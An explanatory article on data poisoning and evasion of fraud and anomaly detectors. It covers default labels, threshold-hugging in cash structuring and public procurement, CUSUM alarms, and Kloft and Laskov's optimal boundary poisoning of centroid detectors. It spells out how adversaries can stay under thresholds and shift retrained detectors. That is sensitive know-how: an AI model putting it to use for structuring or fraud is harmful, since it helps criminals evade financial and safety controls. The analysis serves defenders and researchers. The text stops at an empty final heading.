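# Data poisoning of fraud and anomaly detectors through near-threshold activity and influence over labels

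## How a detector learns from the activity it watches

A fraud detector is a rule or a learned model that scores each event, such as a card payment or a login, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Banks and payment companies run these detectors on their transactions, and security teams run similar ones on network traffic, email and software files. Because fraudsters' methods and honest customers' habits change, operators keep retraining the models, in some systems every night. They retrain them on recent activity, some of which comes from the people the detector is meant to catch.

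Data poisoning means changing what a detector learns by influencing its training data or labels. A label records whether a past event was judged fraudulent or legitimate. An adversary can keep activity just below the detector's alert threshold so that it enters the training data as normal, or influence the people and systems that assign labels. Neither method requires breaking into the bank's computers, because both exploit the bank's routine process for detecting fraud.

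### One payment through the cycle

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes the daily operation of a fraud detection system, with help from an industrial partner that runs one. When a customer pays online, automatic checks confirm that the card is active and the purchase is within the spending limit, and hand-written rules block obvious frauds. The bank authorises the payments that pass, and most of the detection happens after that.

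The system first adds context to the payment, such as the cardholder's average spending and the place of the last purchase. It then scores the payment using rules written by investigators and a classifier trained on past labelled payments, which estimates the probability of fraud. One illustrative rule gives a score of 0.95 to a purchase made less than an hour after another one on a different continent. A high score from either the rules or the classifier produces an alert.

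Investigators have time to check very few alerts (100 cards a day in the paper's experiments), so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues model the day's alerts as the $k$ riskiest payments, where $k$ is the number the team can check. The threshold is then the $k$-th highest score. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since live systems raise alerts as payments arrive. Many institutions use more than one threshold. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the system approves payments below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one and sends the rest to an analyst.

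For each alert, an investigator calls the cardholder, records "genuine" or "fraudulent", and blocks the card if the payment was fraudulent. The investigator typically also checks the card's other recent payments. These verdicts become training labels. At the end of the day the operator retrains the classifier, and the new version scores the next day's payments.

Operators retrain often because stale models perform worse, even though retraining gives an adversary a chance to influence the model. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared a classifier trained on the most recent week of payments, with an unrealistically complete set of labels, against one whose training data lagged by a week. The fresher one did better on every measure they used. An operator who froze the model to keep bad data out would therefore lose some fraud detection.

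In a hypothetical example, a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector raises 10,000 alerts, which include 800 of the fraudulent payments.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| No alert | 200 | 989,800 | 990,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall, the share of all true fraud that the detector catches, is 80%. The missed-fraud rate, the share of payments without an alert that are actually fraudulent, is 200 in 990,000, or about 0.02%. This rate looks negligible almost regardless of how well the detector performs. If the detector caught only 600 frauds with the same number of alerts, recall would drop to 60% and the missed-fraud rate would rise to about 0.04%.

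The bank can count its alerts, and once the investigators have finished it can count the 800. It has no direct way to count the 200. (The fraud in this example is rarer than in the data of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, who had more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders. Recorded fraud there came to about 0.2% of payments, against 0.1% here.)

### Detectors that need labels and detectors that do not

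The classifier in this cycle is supervised, meaning that it learns from past payments labeled as fraudulent or legitimate. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call supervised methods by far the most popular in fraud detection. They use a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees.

An anomaly detector builds a description of normal activity and scores each new event by how far it departs from that description. In peer group analysis, for example, the system clusters customers by profile and flags payments that depart from a cardholder's typical behaviour. Anomaly detection is attractive because an operator can set it up with unlabelled payments, and no one needs to have seen the particular fraud before.

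Anomaly detectors are not fully independent of labels, though. Somebody has to choose the data that represent "normal", and a natural choice is recent activity minus whatever raised an alert. Including an event in the training set then amounts to labeling it normal. A harmful event that raised no alert therefore misleads an anomaly detector just by being in the training data, much as it would mislead a classifier if it were labeled legitimate.

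### Default, late and selective labels

In the example, investigators give verdicts on the 10,000 alerts and on any other payments they check on the same cards. Cardholders dispute a few of the remaining payments, but nearly all go undisputed. After a set number of days without a dispute, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the bank counts a payment as genuine and adds it to the training set. The payment then has a default label, which is a verdict of "legitimate" given because nobody challenged the event.

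The same paper acknowledges that unlabelled payments include both genuine purchases and frauds that neither the system nor the cardholder caught. The default label marks them all as genuine. If the system misses 200 frauds and cardholders dispute 150 of them in time, the other 50 go into the training set as examples of legitimate spending.

Even correct verdicts can take a while. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that, in a real system, the bank had blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. These figures cover only frauds that were noticed, so they don't show how many never get a correct label. Other channels are slower. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, give the example of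 a chargeback, the reversal of a disputed card payment, which confirms a fraud only after weeks.

Because of this delay, the operator must decide how long to wait before labeling an unreported transaction legitimate. Waiting longer gives cardholders time to read their statements and report fraud, so fewer undiscovered frauds are labeled legitimate, but the training data are older by the time they are used.

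The third difficulty is that the control itself affects which verdicts exist. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge released the defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. Anyone testing whether an algorithm would decide better than the judge has no outcomes for the people the judge kept in jail.

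D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the same problem with small loans. If a loan officer had approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, repayment records showed which of them was right, but there were no such records for loans that the officer had refused and the algorithm would have approved.

Fraud detection has a version of this problem. Only payments that raised an alert, other payments on the same cards, and payments that someone disputed have labels based on an actual examination. In one respect this is worse than the bail case, where the data shows which outcomes are missing. A bank that applies default labels marks every unexamined payment "legitimate", so the resulting table looks complete.

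Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call the mechanism that produces the examined cases the alert–feedback interaction. Yesterday's classifier picks the cards, investigators label the payments on those cards, and the labels train tomorrow's classifier. The authors tested a standard correction, importance weighting, which gives each training case the weight

$$w = \frac{P(s=1)}{P(s=1 \mid x, y)},$$

where $x$ is the payment's features, $y$ its true class, and $s=1$ means that the payment ended up among the investigators' verdicts. Cases that were likely to get in count for less, and unlikely ones for more. It made the alerts less precise. The authors' explanation is that the payments most likely to get in are also the ones most likely to be fraud, so the correction played down the most useful examples. As a check they drew the same number of cases at random from payments above €500, in the same proportions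 of fraud and legitimate, and there the correction worked. So the trouble seems to come from the classifier's part in choosing its own training cases, and not from an unrepresentative sample as such.

Training one classifier on the investigators' verdicts and another on the delayed labels, then averaging the two, did help. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe the delayed labels as the only training data free of selection bias, which is true of the selection of payments, since every payment eventually enters the set. The labels themselves can still be wrong, because most are assigned by default.

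Deng proves that an operator cannot determine from such records alone whether the payments a system is approving automatically today, whose true labels have not yet arrived, are legitimate or fraudulent. All of them could be legitimate, or all could be fraudulent, with every score, past audit and label received so far unchanged. The operator therefore needs some way to connect past verdicts to present risk. Deng's framework uses an explicit assumption about how fast the risk can change, applied to randomly chosen audits.

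### Getting past a detector and changing it

Evasion means getting a harmful event past a detector without changing the detector. Poisoning changes the detector. The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, in the edition by NIST (2025), covers both, and the distinction is a good deal older. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call an attack Causative if it influences learning through the training data and Exploratory if it only exploits mistakes the deployed model already makes. They draw a second distinction by the kind of damage. Integrity attacks get harmful events through as missed detections. Availability attacks do their harm mostly through false alarms, by making the system refuse legitimate events. (A further distinction separates attacks on one particular event from attacks on a broad class of them.)

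Their spam-filter examples show how the two distinctions combine. In an Exploratory Integrity attack, a spammer disguises a message so that the current filter lets it through. In a Causative Integrity attack, a spammer who wants to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages use the same words, so a filter that only checks which words appear can't tell them apart. Once the operator has retrained the filter on the harmless message, the advertisement may get through. In a Causative Availability attack, the spammer mixes ordinary words into obvious spam so that the retrained filter starts blocking ordinary mail.

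Barreno and colleagues assume that the learner can get true labels for its training data, perhaps by classifying the data by hand. They add that with careful hand labelling, it is sometimes safe to assume the attacker cannot choose the label. That assumption fails when labels are assigned by default. In the example bank, about 99% of payments raise no alert, and an adversary who can keep a payment from raising an alert or being disputed has in effect chosen its label.

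In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) set poisoning aside to focus on evasion. They argue that outsiders generally cannot reach the training set, and that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to add enough transactions to matter among the huge number a production system handles each day. Two of them, Olivier Caelen and Gianluca Bontempi, also co-wrote the paper with Dal Pozzolo, so they know such systems well.

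The point about access is weaker than the point about volume. According to the earlier paper, undisputed payments enter the training set by default, so a fraudster can add to it without needing access. A few dozen mislabelled payments are unlikely to change what a model learns from a million. But they might matter if they fall in a part of the data with few other payments, or if the model has only 1,000 frauds a month to learn from. Settling this would take experiments, and the results may differ between detectors.

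Activity that passes without an alert can poison the detector. A fraudulent payment just under the alert threshold is evasion when it is made, and it becomes poisoning when the dispute window closes and the operator retrains the detector on it as legitimate. The fraudster need not intend the poisoning or know that the bank retrains its detector. In the example, such payments would be among the 990,000 that raised no alert.

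False verdicts can enter through review and dispute, and they can also affect the 10,000 alerts, because the person who answers the investigator's call may be the fraudster. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, make the general point that many services update their models from users' feedback, which a malicious user can falsify, and that many applications don't guarantee that labels are correct. False verdicts can also make a detector raise alerts on honest customers, if enough customers dispute genuine purchases and the next classifier is trained on those purchases as examples of fraud.

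## Staying just below a fixed threshold

Threshold-hugging means deliberately keeping activity just below a threshold that the adversary knows or has inferred. Some controls are never retrained, so this activity can't change their thresholds. For example, a US bank must report large cash transactions to the government, and the amount that triggers a report stays the same regardless of how customers behave below it. Threshold-hugging against a fixed control is purely evasion because the adversary can't move the threshold.

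If a control acts at an amount $T$, each event kept below it does less than $T$ of harm, but the control doesn't limit the number of events. An adversary who gets $n$ events through can do nearly $nT$ of harm, by repeating them over time or spreading them across accounts and helpers. The threshold still has some use, since every extra event requires more effort from the adversary and gives the defender another chance to notice.

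### Cash deposits

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, US financial institutions must file a currency transaction report when a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Splitting a transaction to avoid the report is called structuring, and it is a federal crime even if the customer earned the cash lawfully.

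The $10,000 threshold dates from 1970. In a June 2026 letter to FinCEN, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) confirmed that it still applies and complained that FinCEN had left it out of a proposed reform. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported in July that FinCEN's director had since said senior Treasury officials may take steps to raise it. The *STREAMLINE Act*, now before Congress, would raise it to $30,000. Someone moving $100,000 without triggering a currency report needs at least ten deposits today and would need at least four under the bill.

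Banks must also report suspicious activity, under a rule that depends on judgement as well as an amount. Mondaq's *FinCEN Publishes FAQs To Reduce Certain Compliance Burdens Associated With SAR Filings* explains that a bank must report transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to avoid the currency report. The threshold is $2,000 for money services businesses, which cash cheques, change currency and transmit money.

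FinCEN analyses these reports in bulk. In December 2025 it announced an operation against more than 100 money services businesses near the Mexican border, based on over 1 million currency reports and about 87,000 suspicious activity reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Recent FinCEN Actions Signal Trump Administration's Focus On Escalating AML Enforcement* (2026), the operation led to six notices of investigation, dozens of referrals to the tax authority and more than 50 compliance letters. It targeted businesses that might be breaking the reporting rules, so its results give little indication of how often depositors structure deposits undetected. Successful structuring produces no currency report, so investigators depend on someone at the bank having become suspicious.

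### Public contracts

Sometimes officials are the ones who stay just below a threshold. In July 2006, a Czech reform allowed public bodies to skip open competition for contracts below a set anticipated value and instead invite at least five bidders of their choosing. The threshold for construction was CZK 20 million, or roughly $1 million. Public bodies estimated the anticipated value themselves before the tender began, so the officials the threshold was meant to restrain also produced the estimate used to determine whether it applied.

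*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) compares contract values before and after the reform. An earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), describes the data, which cover more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion. Palguta and Pertold estimate that 581 more construction contracts fell within CZK 750,000 below the construction threshold than the rest of the distribution would predict. The corresponding excess was 501 for services and 282 for goods. By the draft's rough calculation, officials manipulated about 11% of all contracts awarded under the new procedure.

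After the reform, firms with untraceable owners also became about three times as likely to win construction contracts just below the threshold, an increase of some 3 percentage points. Czech law at the time allowed companies to issue bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them, so nobody could trace the owners. Relative to the anticipated value, the final price was 8.9 percentage points higher when such a firm won than when a firm with traceable owners did. Palguta and Pertold read this as a sign of corruption but acknowledge that the evidence is indirect.

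Czech lawmakers changed the threshold for construction contracts to CZK 10 million in 2012 and CZK 50 million in 2016, according to *Discretion and Political Favoritism* (Celis, Titl and Schotanus, 2024). The study's abstract reports that contracts were concentrated just below the thresholds both before and after these changes.

The practice also appears outside the Czech Republic. Tas (2019) examined European Union procurement data one public authority at a time and found that 10–13% of the authorities examined had a high probability of setting estimated costs just below thresholds. Prices of below-threshold contracts were on average 18–28% higher at these authorities.

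But similar bunching does not always do much damage. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, studied Colombia, where officials must hold an auction for contracts of any value, and the thresholds determine only the type of auction. Officials there also kept contracts below the thresholds, apparently to avoid the more complicated auctions. Around the lower threshold, this did not affect the number of bids or how often the same firms won, and it reduced the final amount paid. The results may differ from the Czech case because staying below the threshold gave Colombian officials a simpler auction, whereas it let Czech officials choose the bidders.

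### Measuring the excess

To measure clustering just below a threshold, an analyst groups events by amount into bins of equal width and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins near the threshold. The curve estimates how many events those bins would have held without the threshold. The excess mass is the observed count just below the threshold minus the estimated count.

Suppose a company requires a second signature on invoices of $10,000 or more. The table shows a year of its invoices. A straight line through the four outer bins falls by 10 invoices per bin and gives the predicted counts for the bins between them.

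| Invoice amount | Observed | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000–8,499 | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| $8,500–8,999 | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| $9,000–9,499 | 205 | 160 | +45 |
| $9,500–9,999 | 285 | 150 | +135 |
| $10,000–10,499 | 70 | 140 | −70 |
| $10,500–10,999 | 100 | 130 | −30 |
| $11,000–11,499 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| $11,500–11,999 | 110 | 110 | 0 |

The two bins below the threshold hold 490 invoices against a prediction of 310, an excess of 180. The two bins above it are 100 short of their prediction. If the only thing suppliers had done was trim invoices to get under the threshold, the excess would equal the shortfall. The other 80 invoices must have another source, such as 40 jobs worth about $19,000 each that suppliers billed in two halves.

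Ivars and Olave Cruz call these two practices contract shifting, which leaves the number of contracts unchanged, and contract splitting, which increases it. They also looked for splits directly, by matching contracts from the same buyer that had similar types, dates, values and durations. Shifting seems to have been the main practice at the lower Colombian threshold and splitting at the higher one.

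Studies often report the excess relative to the average predicted count per bin:

$$b = \frac{\sum_j (C_j - \hat{C}_j)}{\frac{1}{R}\sum_j \hat{C}_j},$$

where $C_j$ is the observed count in bin $j$, $\hat{C}_j$ is the predicted count, and the sums run over the $R$ bins just below the threshold. In the example, $b = 180/155 \approx 1.16$.

For Czech construction contracts, Palguta and Pertold report $b = 9.35$, with a standard error of 1.85. They used bins of CZK 250,000, left out three of them, and fitted a seventh-degree polynomial to the rest. Because $b$ measures the excess relative to the expected count in a single bin, 9.35 can make the excess seem larger than it is. It implies about 62 expected contracts per bin, or about 190 in the three-bin window. The observed number was about 770, roughly four times the expected number.

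The choice of bin also affects $b$. With bins of CZK 200,000 it rose to 11.6, and with bins of CZK 500,000 it fell to 5.5. The count of excess construction contracts was much steadier, staying between 570 and 684 across all the bin widths, polynomials and windows they tried. (The counts for goods and services moved around more.)

Another method is the density-discontinuity test, which the economist Justin McCrary published in 2008. It estimates the density of events just below the threshold, $f_-$, and just above it, $f_+$, using separate local regressions for the two sides. The test statistic is based on

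$$\theta = \ln f_+ - \ln f_-,$$

which is zero if the density has no jump. As a crude version with the invoice table, $\ln(70/285)$ is about −1.40, while the smooth line would give $\ln(140/150)$, about −0.07. For Czech construction the estimate was −3.29, which means that the density just above the threshold was about 4% of the density just below. The test requires no prediction of what the missing bins should contain. On the other hand it mixes the pile below the threshold with the gap above it, and it gives no count of misplaced events.

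Neither method identifies individual events. About 180 of the company's 490 invoices just below the limit are out of place, but someone would have to examine the invoices to find out which ones.

### When honest people bunch too

Thresholds tend to be round numbers, and so do prices and budgets. A supplier may charge $9,999 because it looks cheaper than $10,000, and a shop's weekly takings may happen to total about $9,500. Mondaq reports that under guidance FinCEN and the bank regulators issued in October 2025, transactions at or near $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to file a suspicious activity report. The bank needs some reason to think the customer meant to avoid the currency report.

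An analyst can account for round numbers by comparing the same amounts with and without the threshold. Palguta and Pertold did this using contracts from before the reform. In the last bin below the new threshold, the number of contracts rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. These estimates are smaller than those from the fitted curve, so some of the apparent excess may have come from the ordinary distribution of contract values. The spike also stayed at the legal threshold from 2007 to 2010. If the state had just needed many projects of about that size, the spike would have moved up with construction prices.

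In Colombia, the comparison is between public buyers. The law groups public bodies by annual budget and sets separate thresholds for each group, so two bodies of nearly the same size can face different limits. If each body's contracts cluster just below its own limit, a preference for round numbers is unlikely to explain the pattern.

These comparisons show that the threshold caused the bunching, but not why officials stayed below it. An official who wants to avoid paperwork produces the same spike as one who wants to favour a friend. The Czech evidence on corruption came from data on the winning firms and the prices they got, which are not in the histogram.

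### An alarm that adds up small deviations

Industrial plants face a similar problem. An attacker who can falsify a sensor may want to push a physical quantity, such as water acidity, out of its safe range without setting off an alarm. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, using a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments. They assumed that the attacker knows everything about the alarm, including its threshold.

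The alarm uses a model of the plant to predict each sensor reading. The residual $r_k$ is the difference between the reading at step $k$ and the prediction. A stateless test raises an alert whenever $|r_k|$ exceeds a threshold. An attacker can choose readings that keep $|r_k|$ just below the threshold for as long as the attack lasts, much as a depositor can stay below a $10,000 reporting threshold by repeatedly depositing $9,900.

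The cumulative-sum statistic, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. It starts at $S_0 = 0$, and after each step

$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta).$$

The alarm sounds when the running total $S_k$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and the total then restarts from zero. The constant $\delta$ allows for ordinary error. Residuals smaller than $\delta$ reduce the total and larger ones add to it, so a run of residuals modestly above $\delta$ eventually triggers the alarm even if no single one would.

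This limits what an attacker can sustain. Each step adds at least $|r_k| - \delta$ to the total. If the total starts at zero and has never passed $\tau$ after $n$ steps, then

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} |r_k| \;\le\; \tau + n\delta,$$

and the average deviation per step is at most $\delta + \tau/n$. The attacker can use up $\tau$ once. After that, a constant deviation can be no larger than $\delta$ per step. Suppose a stateless test has a threshold of 10, and a CUSUM has $\delta = 2$ and $\tau = 20$. Over 100 steps the stateless test allows a total deviation of 1,000, and the CUSUM allows 220.

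An operator would therefore like a small $\delta$, but it has to be larger than the average residual in normal operation. Otherwise the total climbs even without an attack, and the alarm keeps sounding. The more accurately the model predicts the plant, the smaller $\delta$ can be.

In the first experiments, both tests caught a faked acidity reading, but only the CUSUM test caught an attack on a pump. Urbina and colleagues were not much reassured by these results because they had not designed the attacks to avoid the alarm. The detection rate is zero by definition against an attacker who always stays below the threshold. They therefore measured how far such an attacker could push the plant per minute without raising an alert, and compared that with the average time between false alarms.

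When the alarm used a simple linear model, the attacker took less than three minutes to push the water's pH below 5, where the acid damages the plant's filters and pipes. With the best nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes. Given enough time, the attacker always reached that level. In a separate test, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by under-reporting its water level. A CUSUM set to give one false alarm about every 170 minutes could prevent a spill, but the stateless test could do so only with a threshold so low that false alarms were frequent. An attacker who controls every sensor and every pump or valve can defeat both tests by reporting exactly the readings the model predicts.

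### Making thresholds harder to hug

The CUSUM works because it adds events together, and a bank can do the same with deposits. US rules already require banks to combine the cash transactions they know one person has made in a business day. A longer window would catch more structuring. With a limit of $20,000 a week, a customer depositing $9,000 a day would cross it on the third day. A shop with legitimate takings of $9,000 a day would cross it too, and such false alarms are the main drawback of longer windows. An adversary can also stay under the weekly limit, and depositing $19,000 a week adds up to nearly $1 million a year. Aggregation also requires the bank to know which accounts belong together. If the adversary uses several people at several banks, no single bank sees the total.

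A second option is to use several overlapping thresholds. FinCEN has done this near the Mexican border, where money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000. The current order runs from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*. Someone moving $100,000 through these businesses without triggering a currency report would need more than 100 transactions, compared with ten under the national rule. FinCEN also encourages the businesses to report transactions that look designed to stay below $1,000, so it evidently expects some customers to adjust to the new threshold.

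The lower threshold produces reports on many more ordinary customers. Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Expanded Southwest Border Geographic Targeting Order* notes that the March 2026 version exempted businesses covered by court injunctions. Anyone trying to avoid a report could take their cash to one of those businesses. Congress is also pressing for fewer low-value reports.

Overlapping controls probably work better when they measure different things. Urbina and colleagues analysed sensor data from a large US water facility and found pairs of signals that moved almost in step. When their model used one signal to help predict the other, an attacker who had compromised only one of the two could not push that signal as far without triggering an alert. The operator has to find such relationships and check that they still hold. An attacker who controls both signals gets around this defence.

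The third option is to keep the threshold secret or make it random. A legal reporting threshold can hardly be kept secret, since thousands of bank employees have to apply it. A private company can hide its threshold, but an adversary may infer it by watching which events pass. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest customers to know why the company stopped a payment. Neither the procurement studies nor Urbina and colleagues tested a hidden threshold, so it is hard to judge how much hiding it would help in practice.

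Random thresholds still leave safe amounts for the adversary if they never fall below a known limit. If the company draws a new threshold uniformly between $8,000 and $10,000 for each invoice, one for $9,900 has a 95% chance of needing a second signature, but one for $7,900 never needs one. The adversary can continue with $7,900 invoices, losing about a fifth of the amount on each. To leave no safe amount, every event needs some chance of review. If each event has an independent probability $p$ of review, and review always reveals the fraud, then $n$ fraudulent events all escape with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 2\%$ and 100 events, that is about 13%.

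The drawback is the time spent reviewing honest events. The example bank in the previous section has 990,000 payments a month without an alert, and reviewing 2% of them would add 19,800 cases to its 10,000 alerts. A bank could review a much smaller share, or concentrate on one band of scores, as some banks do when they test samples from below their alert thresholds. Such a review would usually miss an adversary with only a few large events.

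### When the threshold starts to learn

In all of these cases the control stays the same unless somebody decides to change it. Retraining removes that protection, so staying just below the threshold can poison the detector as well as evade it. If the company replaced its $10,000 rule with an anomaly detector trained on past invoices, the detector would treat the 180 extra invoices as normal and score the next one for $9,900 as a little less unusual.

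The CUSUM alarm has the same weakness if its operator updates $\delta$ from recent readings. An attacker who holds the residual at $\delta$ in every step raises the average residual to $\delta$. Because no alarm sounds, the operator treats the readings as normal and must set the new $\delta$ above that average. The attacker can then sustain a larger deviation.

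## How near-threshold data moves an anomaly detector

An adversary who repeatedly sends activity just below a retrained detector's threshold moves the detector a little each time. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far it can move for a detector simple enough to analyze exactly.

Their detector represents each event as a point whose coordinates are the event's measured features. It keeps the average of its past points, called the centroid, and raises an alert when a new point $x$ lies more than a distance $r$ from the centroid $c$:

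$$\lVert x - c \rVert > r.$$

A point's score is its distance from the average, and the threshold is $r$, so points inside a ball of radius $r$ around the average raise no alert. The detector recalculates the average after each point it accepts, and the ball moves with it.

The attacker wants to get a harmful event, $A$, past the detector, but $A$ currently lies outside the ball. The attacker can send new events but can't change or delete old ones. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker always knows the algorithm and the centroid's position. This assumption is pessimistic, but they point out that anyone who can watch the same traffic can compute nearly the same centroid.

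### The best poison lies on the boundary

Suppose the average covers $n$ points. Each new point gets a weight of $1/n$, and the older ones fade slightly to make room. Write an accepted poisoning point as $x = c + b$, where $b$ is its offset from the centroid. It raised no alert, so $\lVert b \rVert \le r$. The new centroid is

$$c' = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)c + \tfrac{1}{n}x = c + \tfrac{1}{n}b.$$

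Let $u$ be a vector of length one that points from the original centroid towards $A$. The centroid's progress in that direction is

$$\frac{b \cdot u}{n} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert b \rVert}{n} \;\le\; \frac{r}{n}.$$

To reach the full $r/n$, $b$ has to point in the direction $u$ and have length $r$. Threshold-hugging is therefore the most efficient way to poison this detector, and the best poisoning point is $c + ru$, on the edge of the accepted region in the direction of the attack. A point further out would raise an alert and never enter the average, and a point further in would move the average less.

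Kloft and Laskov use $D$ for the centroid's shift towards $A$, measured in radii. If $A$ starts 1.5 radii from the centroid, the detector accepts $A$ once $D$ reaches 0.5.

### How much a long memory helps

With a fixed window of $n$ points, every poisoning point adds $1/n$ to the shift. After $i$ of them,

$$D = \frac{i}{n}.$$

A detector with unlimited memory never discards anything. The $k$-th poisoning point is then one of $n + k$ points and adds only $1/(n+k)$, so

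$$D \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

Solving for $i$ shows that a shift of $D$ takes at least $n(e^{D} - 1)$ poisoning points. This number grows exponentially with $D$ because each poisoning point adds to the data that the next one has to move. The following numbers are for a detector that starts with $n = 1{,}000$ points.

| Shift wanted, in radii | Points needed, fixed window | Points needed, unlimited memory |
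|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | about 105 |
| 0.5 | 500 | about 650 |
| 1 | 1,000 | about 1,720 |
| 2 | 2,000 | about 6,390 |
| 5 | 5,000 | about 147,400 |

Unlimited memory is a strong defence against an attack that starts far outside the ball, but it makes little difference against one that starts just outside. The two columns are almost equal at 0.1 radii.

Averaging over all past events also defeats the purpose of retraining. Once the average covers a million events, a new event moves it by a millionth of the distance between them, whether that event is an attack or an honest change in behaviour. An operator who needs the detector to keep up with changes in customer behaviour has to discard old events, and then the number of events an attacker must inject grows only in proportion to the shift. A larger window raises that number but makes the detector adapt more slowly.

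Kloft and Laskov tested whether other rules for dropping old points would limit the attack. Dropping a random old point gives the same expected shift, $i/n$, and dropping the oldest point is essentially no better. In simulations with 100 points, the shift still grew linearly when the rule dropped the old point nearest to the new one. They had hoped this rule would work better because it preserves variety in the window. When the events had many features, the attack moved the centroid even faster under this rule than under the simple one.

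### When honest events pull the centroid back

We have assumed so far that the attacker supplies every new event. In practice, honest events also arrive and pull the centroid back towards its old position.

Suppose each new event comes from the attacker with probability $v$ and from an honest source otherwise. An attacker's event adds $1/n$ to the shift. An honest event lies, on average, at the original centre, so it reduces the shift by $D/n$. The expected shift therefore changes by

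$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[v - (1 - v)\,E(D)\Big]$$

with each event. It stops growing when the two terms balance, which gives

$$E(D) \;\le\; \frac{v}{1-v}.$$

This limit holds however long the attack lasts. With $v = 5\%$, it is about 0.053 radii. For $n = 1{,}000$, the expected shift reaches 95% of the limit after about 3,150 events, roughly 160 of them the attacker's, and continuing the attack adds very little. The attacker needs to supply a third of the data to reach 0.5 radii and two thirds to reach 2 radii.

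An attacker therefore cannot defeat this detector just by prolonging the attack, and has to raise $v$. Capping any one source's share of the training data is a natural defence. But $v$ is the attacker's share of only the data that the centroid averages. If a bank kept a separate centroid for each merchant, a fraudster could supply a large share of the payments at a small merchant.

The bound assumes that honest events are independent, that they all lie within the original ball, and that their average stays at the original centre. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because operators retrain their detectors when honest behaviour drifts. If it drifted towards the attack, the attacker would get part of the shift without having to cause it. The bound also limits only the expected shift, so a single run can go further, although the variation shrinks as the window grows.

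The first version of the model also includes every honest event in the average, even events that fall outside the ball after it has shifted. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial. In a real system, an honest event outside the shifted ball would raise a false alarm and stay out of the training data. It would not pull the centroid back, so the attack could speed up.

Their remedy is to watch the false alarms. If the share of honest events that raise an alert exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the operator restores a safe earlier version and switches learning off for a time. With this rule, and the extra assumption that honest events spread symmetrically around their centre,

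$$E(D) \;\le\; \frac{v + \alpha(1 - v)}{(1 - v)(1 - \alpha)}.$$

For $v = 5\%$ and $\alpha = 0.5\%$, the limit is about 0.058 radii, hardly more than before. With $\alpha = 2.5\%$, it is about 0.080 radii.

To apply the rule, the operator needs reliable verdicts on alerts to know how many are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest learning from new data only after holding it back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate. An attacker can also use the rule to stop the learning, by pushing the ball until false alarms rise, which could leave a bank running a stale model.

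### A test on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tried this on 2,950 web server requests recorded at the Fraunhofer FIRST research institute in Germany. For the harmful events, they generated 69 attacks of 20 kinds with Metasploit, a toolkit security testers use to simulate break-ins. The features were short byte sequences within each request.

In the first experiment the attacker controlled all new traffic, and the detector used the rule that drops the nearest old point. The initial window held 250 requests, and the attacker needed at most 35% of that number in poisoning requests to get an exploit accepted. The centroid moved about half as fast as the simple formula predicts, probably because the attacker could only approximate the ideal point with a real sequence of bytes.

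The second experiment measured how far each kind of attack lay outside the ball and calculated the share of traffic an attacker would have to supply to bring it inside. The distances ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii, and the corresponding shares from 5.5% to 15.2%. A poisoning simulation then tested the theory on the hardest case, an exploit against a Microsoft web server. The attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%, which closely matches the predicted 15.2%.

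These are large shares for a busy website, and Kloft and Laskov expect that the break-in would not be worth the effort of generating so much traffic. An attacker could reach the same shares more easily on a quiet server. The distances are all below 0.2 radii, a range where giving the detector a longer memory barely increases the effort an attacker needs.

### Making erratic traffic look normal

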